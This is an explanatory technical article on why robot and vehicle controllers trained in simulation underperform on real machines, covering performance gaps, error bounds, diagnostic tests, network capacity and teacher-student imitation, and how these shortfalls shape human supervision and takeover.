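# Why robots and vehicles trained in simulation perform below their best in the real world, and when people need to step in

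## What simulation training is and what it means to perform below the best

Simulation training develops the controller of a robot or vehicle inside a computer model of the world. A simulator computes how the machine's body moves, what its cameras would show and what happens when it touches something. A learning algorithm adjusts the controller over many simulated attempts until it does the task well. Engineers then load the controller onto the physical machine, a step roboticists call sim-to-real transfer. Simulated attempts cost little, run faster than real time and injure nobody. But the controller often does worse on the machine than it did in the simulator, and how much worse directly affects how closely people have to watch it.

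A controller can lose most of its success rate when it moves from simulation to a real robot. In *R2S-EGO*, Fang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to approach a chair, turn round and sit, guided by the camera in its head. Five controllers trained on scenes rebuilt from photographs with an existing tool, GaussGym. They succeeded in 87.2% of simulated attempts but only 4 of 40 attempts on the real robot. In one failure the robot sat too early and missed the seat; in another its foot hit the chair. Five more controllers had the same training and simulated physics but more faithful pictures of the scene, and they succeeded in 97.6% of simulated attempts and 33 of 40 real ones. The operator knew which controller was running, and each controller had only eight real attempts. Still, the worst controller trained on the better pictures succeeded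 six times out of eight, while the best GaussGym controller succeeded twice. An operator relying on the simulated results would have expected the GaussGym controllers to need help in about one attempt in eight, but on the real robot they failed in nine out of ten.

### Policy, environment, reward and return

The controller in such a system is a policy, the learned rule that turns what the machine senses into what it does. The agent is the machine acting by its policy, and the environment is everything the policy acts on, including the robot's own limbs. To train the policy, the designer defines a reward, a number that scores each step. For example, a robot might get ten points for lifting a bottle and a small penalty for moving its joints abruptly.

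The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A real robot never receives the full state. Its camera images and joint readings leave out details such as the friction of the floor and objects hidden behind a chair. The partially observed version, the POMDP, therefore adds a sensor model $O(z \mid s)$, the probability of observation $z$ in state $s$. The agent acts on a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over states that it updates from past actions and observations.

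The return is the total reward a policy collects over a task. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, write the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal{M}$ as

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for finishing and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Finishing at step 100 then gives a discounted reward of 0.37, and finishing at step 200 gives 0.13. Most robot experiments instead report a success rate, which counts both runs equally.

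### Reality gap, performance gap and suboptimality

The literature uses overlapping names for three different quantities, and they can move independently of one another.

The reality gap is a difference between two environments, the simulated $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the real $\mathcal{M}_r$. Aljalbout and colleagues split it mainly into a part for dynamics and a part for perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a))\big]$$

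$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

Here $D$ is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The survey also includes differences in actuation, such as motors that lag behind their commands, and in system design, such as safety limits that exist only on the real machine. These formulas don't include reward, so the measured gap can be large even when the simulator's errors don't affect the task.

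The performance gap belongs to one particular policy. It is the difference between that policy's return in simulation and its return in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right|$$

The absolute value doesn't show whether a policy did better in simulation or in the real world, and studies have found both. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In one group of tasks, much of the trouble came from a real plastic bin that weighed far less than its simulated copy and slid away more easily. *DREAM* (2026), which also rebuilt real scenes in a simulator, reports the opposite. With one exception, success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than in the real world.

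Suboptimality compares a policy with the best one possible in the same real environment. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, define it as

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*,1}(s_1) - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*,1}(s_1)$$

where $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the real environment, $s_1$ the starting state, $V^{\pi}$ the return that the policy can expect from there, without discounting, and $V^{*}$ the return of an optimal policy. The simulator has dropped out of the formula altogether. Unfortunately Chen and colleagues call this quantity the "sim-to-real gap", and in their introduction they use the same phrase for the mismatch between simulated and real environments. A claim that some method yields a small sim-to-real gap means little until one has checked which definition its author had in mind.

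A line of algebra connects suboptimality with the performance gap. Write $J_s$ and $J_r$ for the policy's return in simulation and in reality, and $V^*$ for the best return possible in reality:

$$V^{*} - J_r = (V^{*} - J_s) + (J_s - J_r)$$

The last bracket is the performance gap with its sign restored. It can be zero while the other bracket is large.

That happens in practice. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, started with policies that a robot arm and hand had learned from human demonstrations, then improved them in simulation by several methods. Residual-RL adds small corrections to the original policy. FPO optimises freely in the simulator. SCORE, their own method, stays at or close to actions that the original policy could already produce. Three of their results, with success rate standing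 in for return:

| Task and method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Performance gap | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate into dish rack, Residual-RL | 47.7% | 45.0% | 2.7 points | at least 45 points |
| Screwing in a light bulb, FPO | 99.8% | 37.5% | 62.3 points | about 62.5 points |
| Pouring a ball into a cup, SCORE | 21.7% | 88.9% | 67.2 points | at most 11.1 points |

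The dish-rack policy performed almost the same on the robot as in simulation, but it was a poor policy, because SCORE reached 90% on the same task. If 90% is the best possible, the two brackets are 42.3 and 2.7 points. The ball-pouring policy has the largest performance gap of the three but is the closest to optimal. The last two rows should be read with caution because they rest on eight and nine real trials, and the real trials often began from easier positions than the simulated ones. The dish-rack comparison is firmer, with 9 successes in 20 trials against 18 in 20 for SCORE.

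Experimenters usually don't know the best possible return, so they compare a policy with the best one they have seen, which gives a lower limit on the policy's suboptimality. Chen and colleagues also let their ideal policy see the full state, so a robot with one camera may be unable to match it.

Aljalbout and colleagues give the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing the performance gap, but a small gap alone is not enough. A robot that never moves gets no reward in the simulator or in reality, so its performance gap is zero. Someone planning supervision needs to know the real return first, because it determines how often the machine will need help. Suboptimality then shows how much of that help better training could remove. The performance gap shows only how far to trust the simulator's forecast.

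### The 2020 debates on simulation

Roboticists disagree about whether to close the reality gap or to accept it and train policies that cope. *Sim2Real in Robotics and Automation* (Höfer, Bekris and colleagues, 2021) is a short journal editorial summarising a workshop on this question, and *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (Höfer, Bekris and colleagues, 2020) is a longer account. The workshop, part of the 2020 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, had three debates, a panel discussion and 18 short research abstracts. The organisers assigned sides in each debate, two people against two, so the arguments show what can be said for a position, not what the debaters believe. The longer account presents the sides separately, but the editorial merges them into general considerations, so someone who reads only the editorial could mistake an assigned argument for a finding.

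The first motion was that sim-to-real work is a waste of time and money. Its proponents pointed to OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's cube. The project took several thousand dollars of simulation and over a year of development before the policies worked on hardware. They suggested that renting apartments and sending robots through them might yield more varied data for less money. Their opponents answered that this was a first attempt at a very hard problem and that costs would fall. They also argued that a policy must succeed in simulation before it can succeed in reality. The proponents replied that a crude simulator can make a task harder than it really is, and later results from *DREAM* and the ball-pouring task give this some support.

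The motion in the second debate was that the subject is old news. Proponents traced its methods to work from the 1960s to the 1980s on system identification, which fits a model's parameters to measurements, and on adaptive control, which retunes a controller while it runs. Both sides agreed that some reality gap will always remain, however sophisticated simulators become, and this is the point that matters most for supervision. The opponents saw the gap as a reason for a separate field that studies how to get useful information out of inaccurate models, while the proponents thought such a field would be robust control under a new name.

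The third motion was that successful transfer requires accurate simulation. Its defenders argued that an agent trained in an imprecise simulator has to unlearn much of what it learned, and that domain randomization, which trains a policy across many varied simulators, does not scale to complex tasks. The other side argued that accurate modelling is expensive and often infeasible, and that imperfect simulators make policies more resilient. Views in the abstracts also differed. Zhang considered simulators of physical contact too poor for any useful transfer in contact-rich tasks, while Dao and colleagues had used one, without domain randomization, to train a controller that made a real two-legged robot walk.

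Speakers on both sides of the third motion wanted simulators that estimate where their predictions are uncertain. These estimates are hard to obtain, but they could reveal likely failures early and show where to collect real data. They would also help people decide sensibly where someone should stay close to the machine.

One open question in the longer account is how to reach production-level performance, which it puts at 99.99% success, or one failure in 10,000 attempts. The editorial includes the question but not the figure. At the rate they showed on hardware, the better G1 controllers of Fang and colleagues would fail about 1,750 times in 10,000 attempts.

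Höfer and colleagues do not discuss human takeover in either version; the human effort they describe is engineers tuning simulators and training. They discuss the reality gap and the scarcity of real data, but run no experiment on model capacity, the range of behaviours a policy can represent. The division of a robot's shortfall into three causes (a policy that is too limited, too little data and an inaccurate simulator) comes from wider learning theory, not from the workshop.

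### Poor behaviour, failure and the people who respond

A policy performing below its best may be slow, timid or jerky, or stop unnecessarily. It may also collide, fall or drop what it is carrying. Success rates don't clearly separate these two kinds of problem, so *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) lists completion and types of failure separately from path length, smoothness and time. In *RoboEval* (2025), two policies packed a box about equally often, 54% and 48% of the time with a margin of 14 points on each, but one moved the arm 4.6 metres to do it and the other 1.7 metres, with a quarter of the jerk.

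Errors in the simulator can cause either problem. Aljalbout and colleagues report in their survey that communication delays lead to freezing and slowdown, and that simplified geometry leads to collisions. The light-bulb policy that Yu and colleagues trained with FPO twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table.

An imminent collision leaves seconds or less to react, so a person can prevent it only if they are already watching and able to intervene. When a robot hesitates, someone elsewhere has time to look at the problem, or engineers can address it in the next round of training. Human supervisors also step in when nothing has failed. In a pilot study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and intervened when its progress looked slow. Their corrections were also suboptimal. The sample is small, but a staffing estimate that counts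 only failures will probably be too low.

California has drawn a similar line for self-driving cars. The state used to require test companies to report every disengagement of the automated system, including routine and precautionary ones. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, those reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because the system has malfunctioned or degraded, and the rules define the immobilization of a driverless vehicle separately. Records from these cars do not isolate the loss from simulation training, because companies train most commercial self-driving systems on logs of real driving as well as in simulation.

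An intervention is any human action that changes what the deployed machine does, and a takeover is an intervention in which the human assumes control. A supervisor's options depend on where they are. For example, the test driver in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately.

A distant person has a smaller role in remote assistance. When the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, the assistant offers information or advice, such as a new route or a revised goal, and the vehicle keeps control of its own motion. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes driving and immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, so an assistant cannot be relied on to prevent a crash two seconds away. BSI also excludes the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or leaves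 its operational design domain, the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may run on its own.

In remote driving, or teleoperation, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. BSI also counts a person who monitors the road remotely in order to make immediate safety-critical interventions, even if they never have to intervene. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025) notes that "teleoperation" has no consistent definition in the literature, so the term needs some care in contracts and job titles.

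A bystander may have only a stop button. Stopping is often the right outcome for a road vehicle, whose minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. Stopping suits other machines less well. A humanoid that loses power halfway onto a chair will fall. Fang and colleagues ran their G1 humanoid under a slack overhead tether that took its weight only when it lost its balance.

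## Working out which cause is responsible

The three possible causes of a shortfall (a limited policy, too little data or training, and an inaccurate simulator) need different remedies. Engineers who enlarge the network when the simulator models friction incorrectly, or improve the simulator when the policy has had very little training, can do a lot of work without reducing how often a person has to step in.

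### Splitting the loss into four parts

Write $R$ for a policy's return in reality and $S$ for its return in simulation. Three policies matter here. The best possible policy in the real environment is $p^*$. The policy with the highest simulated return among all those that the chosen network could represent is $q$. The policy that training actually produced is $t$. Start from the suboptimality $R(p^*) - R(t)$, then subtract and add back $S(p^*)$, $S(q)$ and $S(t)$:

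$$R(p^*) - R(t) = [R(p^*) - S(p^*)] + [S(p^*) - S(q)] + [S(q) - S(t)] + [S(t) - R(t)]$$

The inserted terms cancel, so the equation is exact however bad the simulator is. This table works it through with invented success rates:

| Part | Invented rates | Loss | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R(p^*) - S(p^*)$ | 0.99 − 0.97 | 0.02 | Simulator mismatch, for the best real policy |
| $S(p^*) - S(q)$ | 0.97 − 0.96 | 0.01 | Limited capacity |
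| $S(q) - S(t)$ | 0.96 − 0.93 | 0.03 | Limited data or training |
| $S(t) - R(t)$ | 0.93 − 0.85 | 0.08 | Simulator mismatch, for the trained policy |

The losses add up to 0.14, the difference between 0.99 and 0.85. More training in the same simulator could recover 0.03 of that if the performance gap stayed at 0.08. But Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors, so the gap may not stay at 0.08.

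The two simulator parts have to be read together because they can cancel. Suppose a simulator overrated every policy by 0.05. Then $R(p^*) - S(p^*)$ would be −0.05 and $S(t) - R(t)$ would be 0.05. Such a simulator forecasts real performance poorly but does no harm to training, since it still ranks policies correctly. In the invented example, the simulator underrates the best policy and overrates the trained one, so both errors add to the shortfall. *SO-101 Bench* is fairly reassuring on this point. Its simulated success rates were too high, but comparisons between policies carried over to the real robot.

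The capacity part, $S(p^*) - S(q)$, can be positive only if the network cannot represent $p^*$, because $q$ has the highest simulated score of any policy the network can represent. A zero or negative value doesn't show that the network can represent $p^*$, since $q$ may score well because of the simulator's errors. If $p^*$ is allowed to use the full state, some of this loss comes from missing information, which a larger network would not recover.

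Engineers can measure only $S(t)$ and $R(t)$ directly, and measuring $R(t)$ takes many real attempts. With 34 successes in 40, the 95% margin is about 11 percentage points either way, too wide to show that a gap of 8 points exists. With 170 in 200, it is about 5 points. To estimate $S(q)$, they can do several longer training runs of the same network and take the best score on fresh simulated cases. This score is a lower limit on $S(q)$, and if it is too low, some of the training loss will be counted as capacity loss. For $p^*$, they have to substitute the best available controller that runs both in simulation and on the robot, so the total is also only a lower limit.

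Theorists also find it hard to separate errors caused by limited network capacity from those caused by incomplete training. The error bound in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a mathematical study of delegation to AI, has separate terms for using an approximate model and for restricting the policy to current observations, but it combines the network's limits and unfinished training in a single residual term.

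The split works best for a policy trained in simulation. Most commercial self-driving systems also learn from logs of real driving, so a driving policy may score below $q$ because it learned something from those logs that the simulator does not reward.

### How far a simulator's errors can spread

The simulation lemma puts an upper limit on the performance gap using only the simulator's accuracy. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It gives the accuracy a model needs to predict every policy's return within a chosen margin. The form below is a later restatement.

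Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments. Let $P$ and $\hat P$ be the real and simulated probabilities of the next state when the policy acts. The error $e$ is the largest total variation distance between them in any state, which is the most probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states in one step. Let $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ be the policy's expected real and simulated returns from state $s$, with discount factor $\gamma$. No return can exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the total from a reward of 1 at every step.

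Each return equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected return from the next state. Subtracting one such equation from the other gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big) V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big)$$

The sum with $P - \hat P$ is the error from this one step. It moves at most $e$ of probability between states whose values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it contributes at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. The sum with $V - \hat V$ averages the errors at later states, so it contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in any state. Therefore $\Delta \le \gamma e/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and

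$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If $e$ is 0.001, the simulated return can be wrong by at most 9.9. If $e$ is 0.01, the limit is 99, which is almost useless because it is so close to the highest possible return.

Small errors accumulate because each step brings a new chance of landing in the wrong state, and a wrong state can spoil the reward for all the steps that remain. A longer horizon therefore increases both the number of chances for error and the reward that each error can affect. A discount of 0.99 gives weight to roughly the next 100 steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such error is about 10% at $e = 0.001$ and 63% at $e = 0.01$. Imitation has a similar problem. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a policy that copies an expert with error rate $\epsilon$ can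 incur an extra cost of order $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, because early mistakes lead to states that no demonstration covered.

The bound is usually pessimistic, partly because of the way the proof counts. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, it lets the simulator misplace a fresh $e$ of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the share on which simulation and reality still agree, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps, and obtain

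$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

This gives 9.0 for $e = 0.001$ and 49.7 for $e = 0.01$. Lobel and Parr show that no smaller limit is possible under the same assumptions by constructing a case that reaches it. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in one environment, but in the other it has probability $e$ at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave.

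A humanoid that falls and cannot get up comes close to that case, but most errors are milder. A gripper that lands a millimetre to the left can correct itself at the next step. In the university lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson proves an exact version of the lemma. It contains the product $(P - \hat P)V$, so a misplaced probability matters only if it moves the agent between states of different value. The bound also takes $e$ from the worst state, even if the policy never visits it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a variant that uses the error on the collected data, plus a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

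Total variation is also an awkward measure for machines that move smoothly. If two deterministic simulators place an arm a millimetre apart, their predictions don't overlap at all, so $e$ is 1. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) has a bound based on distance instead, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it applies only where small differences in state barely grow from one step to the next. It doesn't apply where a small difference in position decides whether a peg enters a hole or jams on the rim.

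Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator has a suboptimality in reality of at most twice the value error. The four-part equation gives the same limit because, with no loss from capacity or training, $S(p^*) - S(t)$ is zero or negative, so only the two simulator parts can add to the suboptimality. With the classic bound and $e = 0.01$, this limit is 198, which is above the maximum possible suboptimality of 100.

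### A bound from domain adaptation

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, take their diagnostic terms from domain adaptation, the study of predictors that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{sim}}(h) + \frac{d}{2} + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is a yes-or-no predictor, for example one that judges whether a grasp will hold. Its error is $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ on simulated data and $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ on data from the real robot. The divergence $d$ compares how often pairs of predictors disagree on simulated inputs with how often they disagree on real ones. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any one predictor of the same type could reach on both kinds of data.

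The simulation error $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ combines capacity and training, which the four-part equation separates. But the bound distinguishes two kinds of simulator mismatch. More varied images should help if simulated images merely look too clean, but not if simulated rubber grips where real rubber slips, because then the right answer itself has changed. He and Xu put touch in the second group and expect correcting the simulator to work better there than randomization alone, though nobody has yet run a controlled study of how well randomization transfers touch.

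They call the bound "an organizing analogy for robot policies" and warn that it is neither a guarantee for control nor a score anyone can compute. It assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, but a robot's mistakes change what it sees next. It is also an inequality, so its terms don't show how much of an observed loss each cause produced.

### Five diagnostic tests

Engineers cannot tell from either bound what causes a particular robot's failures, so they have to experiment. The tests below that need only a simulator come before those that need the real machine.

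| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the policy on held-out simulated cases | Poor even on training cases | Capacity or unfinished training |
| | Good on training cases, poor on new ones | Too little or too narrow data |
| | Good on both, poor on the robot | Simulator mismatch |
| 2. Enlarge the policy | Simulated success rises | Limited capacity |
| 3. Add training data | Success on held-out cases rises | Limited data |
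| 4. Replay real actions in the simulator | Simulated motion departs from the recording | Wrong dynamics or actuation |
| | Motion matches, but the policy fails on the robot | Sensing, timing or the definition of success |
| 5. Fit the simulator to real logs and retrain | Real success rises | Simulator mismatch |

**Held-out cases** use starting positions, objects and physical parameters that training never used. They are a better test than training cases because, as *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows, optimising on a limited number of simulated variants systematically overestimates performance in the target environment. But held-out cases still share the simulator's errors. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller to swing a pendulum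 upright by moving the cart it hangs from. The controller worked in a noiseless simulator. In the lab, it switched the motor voltage from nearly one limit to the other in under 0.05 seconds, and the cart's plastic wheel broke after about two seconds. The same rapid switching appeared when they added moderate noise to the simulation, so a noisier simulated test could have revealed the fault before the wheel broke.

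The choice of score also matters. Of the seven later controllers that Xu and Tran tabulate, the one with the highest average reward in clean simulation never brought the pendulum near upright. The only one that worked in the lab ranked sixth on reward, but it was also the only one to reach the upright region in all 100 simulated attempts under the most severe noise. This was one small campaign on one machine, but it is a good reason to record successes under disturbance as well as reward.

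**Enlarging the policy** means retraining with a bigger network or a longer memory and leaving everything else alone. If nothing improves, the network may still be too small, because a larger one often needs more data before it does any better. A scaling formula from language modelling, which *Physical AI* discusses with reservations about robots, makes this easier to see:

$$L = L_{\text{floor}} + aN_{\text{par}}^{-\alpha} + bN_{\text{data}}^{-\beta}$$

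The loss $L$ has one term that shrinks with the number of parameters and another that shrinks with the amount of data. If the parameter term contributes 0.02 and the data term 0.10 (invented numbers), even an infinitely large network would lower the loss by only 0.02. A test of a larger network should also count completed tasks, since prediction error on held-out data is a weak guide to success. Another useful test is to give the policy facts that only the simulator knows, such as the friction of the floor. If that helps and a larger network doesn't, the policy lacks information.

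**Adding training data** to test whether a shortage of data is responsible can mislead in either direction. Robot trajectories resemble one another so closely that much of a large dataset acts like repeated data, so if performance doesn't improve, the new data may have been too similar to the old. If performance improves after real data are added, the improvement could come from the larger training set or from the correct physics in the real data. A comparison run with the same amount of extra simulated data helps to tell these apart.

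**Replaying real actions** sends the commands recorded on the robot to the simulated robot, from the same starting position. Nothing corrects the motion along the way, so a small error at the start can decide the outcome. *R2S-Eval* (2026) notes that a slight error in an object's position can change the timing of contact and turn a real success into a simulated failure. Its procedure therefore allows up to eight attempts, shifting the object by up to a centimetre along each horizontal axis and turning it. This is sensible for producing simulated trajectories but less so for diagnosis, because a success found after several attempts can hide incorrect physics. *RoboSnap* (2026), which rebuilds scenes from recordings, treats replay success mainly as a measure of how accurately the scene was recovered.

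Replay can still be informative over many episodes. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), replay and reality agreed on success or failure in 765 of 897 episodes. The direction of the disagreements is also a clue to the cause. When a robot packed soft toys, replay succeeded where the real robot failed more often than the reverse, probably because the simulator simplified contact or friction. *SO-101 Bench* ran policies afresh in paired simulated and real episodes, and found that 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot.

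If the replayed motion matches, the next step is to compare simulated and real sensor readings in the same state and measure the delay between sensing and acting. The definition of success also needs checking, because a simulator may count a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture.

**Fitting the simulator and retraining** starts by adjusting the simulator's parameters until it reproduces real recordings. *REALM* (2025) fits 14 parameters for joint friction and motor inertia by minimising the squared difference between real and simulated joint positions. Copying controller settings between the robot and the simulator is not enough. *Tac2Real* (2026) compared 20 random pairs of controller settings and found that more similar settings did not reliably produce more similar motions.

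A simulator can be fitted closely to recorded motion and still have the wrong cause corrected. According to *Physical AI*, different combinations of motor strength, payload and gain can produce nearly identical trajectories, and a learned correction may compensate for an error from elsewhere in the system. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot whose observed state is the same on snow and on dry ground, though it moves differently on each. Fitting one friction value to both would give a compromise that is wrong for both, and the robot would still need some way to tell the surfaces apart. Confirming a fit also requires new recordings at other speeds and loads, because the recordings used for fitting cannot confirm it.

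Some errors in a simulator can't be fixed by adjusting its parameters. *Physical AI* gives the hypothetical case of robots that keep stalling when they pull on office-kitchen drawers at one site. In a simulated copy, the robot's approach looks right but the drawer opens easily, which suggests that the simulated drawer is wrong. Engineers measure the force of a pull and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the model lacks, and that no change to its friction value would have added. They add both parts to the model, fit their parameters, retrain, and test on other drawers at that site and elsewhere.

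Retraining in a corrected simulator gives the policy more practice as well as better physics, so either could explain an improvement. To separate the two, engineers should give a second copy of the policy the same extra training in the old simulator. Even with this control, the causes may interact. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the real success rate is 0.85, a larger network leaves it there, a corrected simulator raises it to 0.88, and the two together raise it to 0.95. Someone who tested only the larger network would conclude that capacity doesn't matter, but it adds 7 percentage points once the simulator is corrected. When two causes are plausible, testing all four combinations is safer than changing one thing at a time.

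## When the policy or its training data is the limit

Even with a perfect simulator, a machine would fall short of its best if its network were too small, if its sensors missed something it needed, or if its training had never covered the situation it faces. When a study trains and tests a policy in the same simulator, there is no reality gap, so any remaining loss must come from one of these causes. Missing information can be mistaken for limited capacity in the four-part split, but it needs a different remedy.

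### Network size, memory and the on-board computer

The networks that control humanoid robots have mostly been small, often three layers trained on a few processors for a single task. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, tested whether larger ones do better. They trained a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid to reproduce recorded human movements, including walking, dancing and sword fighting. All the training took place in simulation, with a reward for keeping each part of the body close to the recording. They scaled up the network, the data and the computing separately:

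| What they varied | Smallest | Between | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 million | 16 million | 42 million |
| Frames of recorded movement | 4 million | 10 and 22 million | 100 million |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| Processor hours | about 2,000 | about 9,000 | about 21,000 |

The main test used 7,016 simulated clips of kinds of movement absent from training. An attempt failed if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot strayed more than 25 cm from the recording. The smallest network succeeded on 98.0% of clips and the largest on 99.6%, or about 140 failures compared with 28. More data and more computing also raised the success rate. Every run had 50,000 training steps, but runs with more processors used a larger batch of simulated experience at each step.

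Luo and colleagues then ran each of 124 movements once in simulation and once on the real robot. All 124 succeeded in simulation and 123 on the robot, though with so few trials the true failure rate could be several per cent. The average error in joint position rose from 22.3 mm to 25.7 mm. Most of the increase was in the feet, where the error nearly doubled, from 29.0 mm to 53.7 mm. Every real trial used the largest network, so the network sizes were compared only in simulation.

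A policy's capacity depends on its internal code and memory as well as its parameter count. The G1 controller compresses each movement command into a short code before acting on it. With a code half as long and half as finely graded, success on the unfamiliar clips fell from 98.8% to 96.9%, in single runs on 32 processors. The controller also receives only the last ten readings from its joints, which cover a fifth of a second, so it cannot infer anything that takes longer to show in those readings. Memory matters most in training across varied simulators, where the policy has to infer the physics of the current simulator from experience.

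The robot's onboard computer limits both the policy's size and its memory. The G1's controller makes 50 decisions a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each. On a Jetson Orin, a compact Nvidia computer that fits inside the robot, the 42-million-parameter network needs 1 to 2 ms. If computing time grew in proportion to size, a network ten times larger would need 10 to 20 ms and would only just fit within the limit. It would also delay every command, and a later port of the same controller to a smaller robot shows how much harm a delay of about that length can do.

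Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026), in *SONIC-K1*, kept the design and trained a 25-million-parameter version for the Booster K1, a humanoid with 22 joints. They trained it for 135 hours on one shared processor, using 9,991 clips, about a thirtieth of the original number. The policy still succeeded on 97.4% of 1,985 held-out clips in simulation. But on the real K1, its legs shook whenever it stepped or turned. The simulator had allowed the knee almost three times the torque the robot permits, and had no delay between command and movement. When the researchers imposed the real torque limits in simulation, the success rate was 95.5% with a 20 ms delay and 76.7% with a 40 ms delay.

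They trained the same network for another 4,000 steps with the correct limits, random delays of up to 40 ms, slightly varied motor settings and a penalty for straining the motors. Success at 40 ms rose to 96.6%, and the shaking stopped in their runs on the robot. The network was the same size, so capacity was not the problem. The extra training alone is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because success on the ordinary test without delay did not change. That leaves simulator mismatch, which an engineer watching the legs could easily have mistaken for a weak policy.

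### Teachers that see more than their students

Learning a task from camera images by trial and error is slow. Roboticists therefore often train in two stages, a method sometimes called learning by cheating:

1. A privileged teacher learns the task in simulation, or an engineer programs it, using facts that only the simulator can supply, such as the exact position of every object.
2. The teacher performs the task many times. At each step the simulator records the teacher's action together with what the real machine's sensors would have shown.
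3. A student policy learns to predict the teacher's action from the sensor data alone.
4. Engineers load the student onto the machine and leave the teacher behind.

The trouble comes when the teacher's choice depends on something the student cannot sense. Suppose a van blocks the middle of a road. In state A there is a gap on its left, in state B there is a gap on its right, and the two states are equally common. The teacher knows which side is open and steers left (−1) in A and right (+1) in B. The student's camera shows the same picture in both, so the student must choose the same steering $a$ in both. If training minimises the squared difference from the teacher, the average error is

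$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

The choice with the lowest error is $a = 0$, which steers straight into the van and still leaves an error of 1. A student that picked a side at random would do better but would still crash half the time. Neither a million more demonstrations nor a larger network would help, because the teacher would still go left half the time and the student would still receive the same picture. The student should slow down and edge sideways until it can see the gap, but no demonstration shows this because the teacher never needs to do it.

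Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured this imitation gap in simulated tasks. In Corners, the agent starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and has to reach one of the corners, but only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid of obstacles, and the student sees only the three cells in front of it while the teacher sees every neighbouring cell. In CollectHealth, the agent gathers boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they are, while the student has a camera.

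| Success rate | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Student that copies it | 24% | 12% | 28% |
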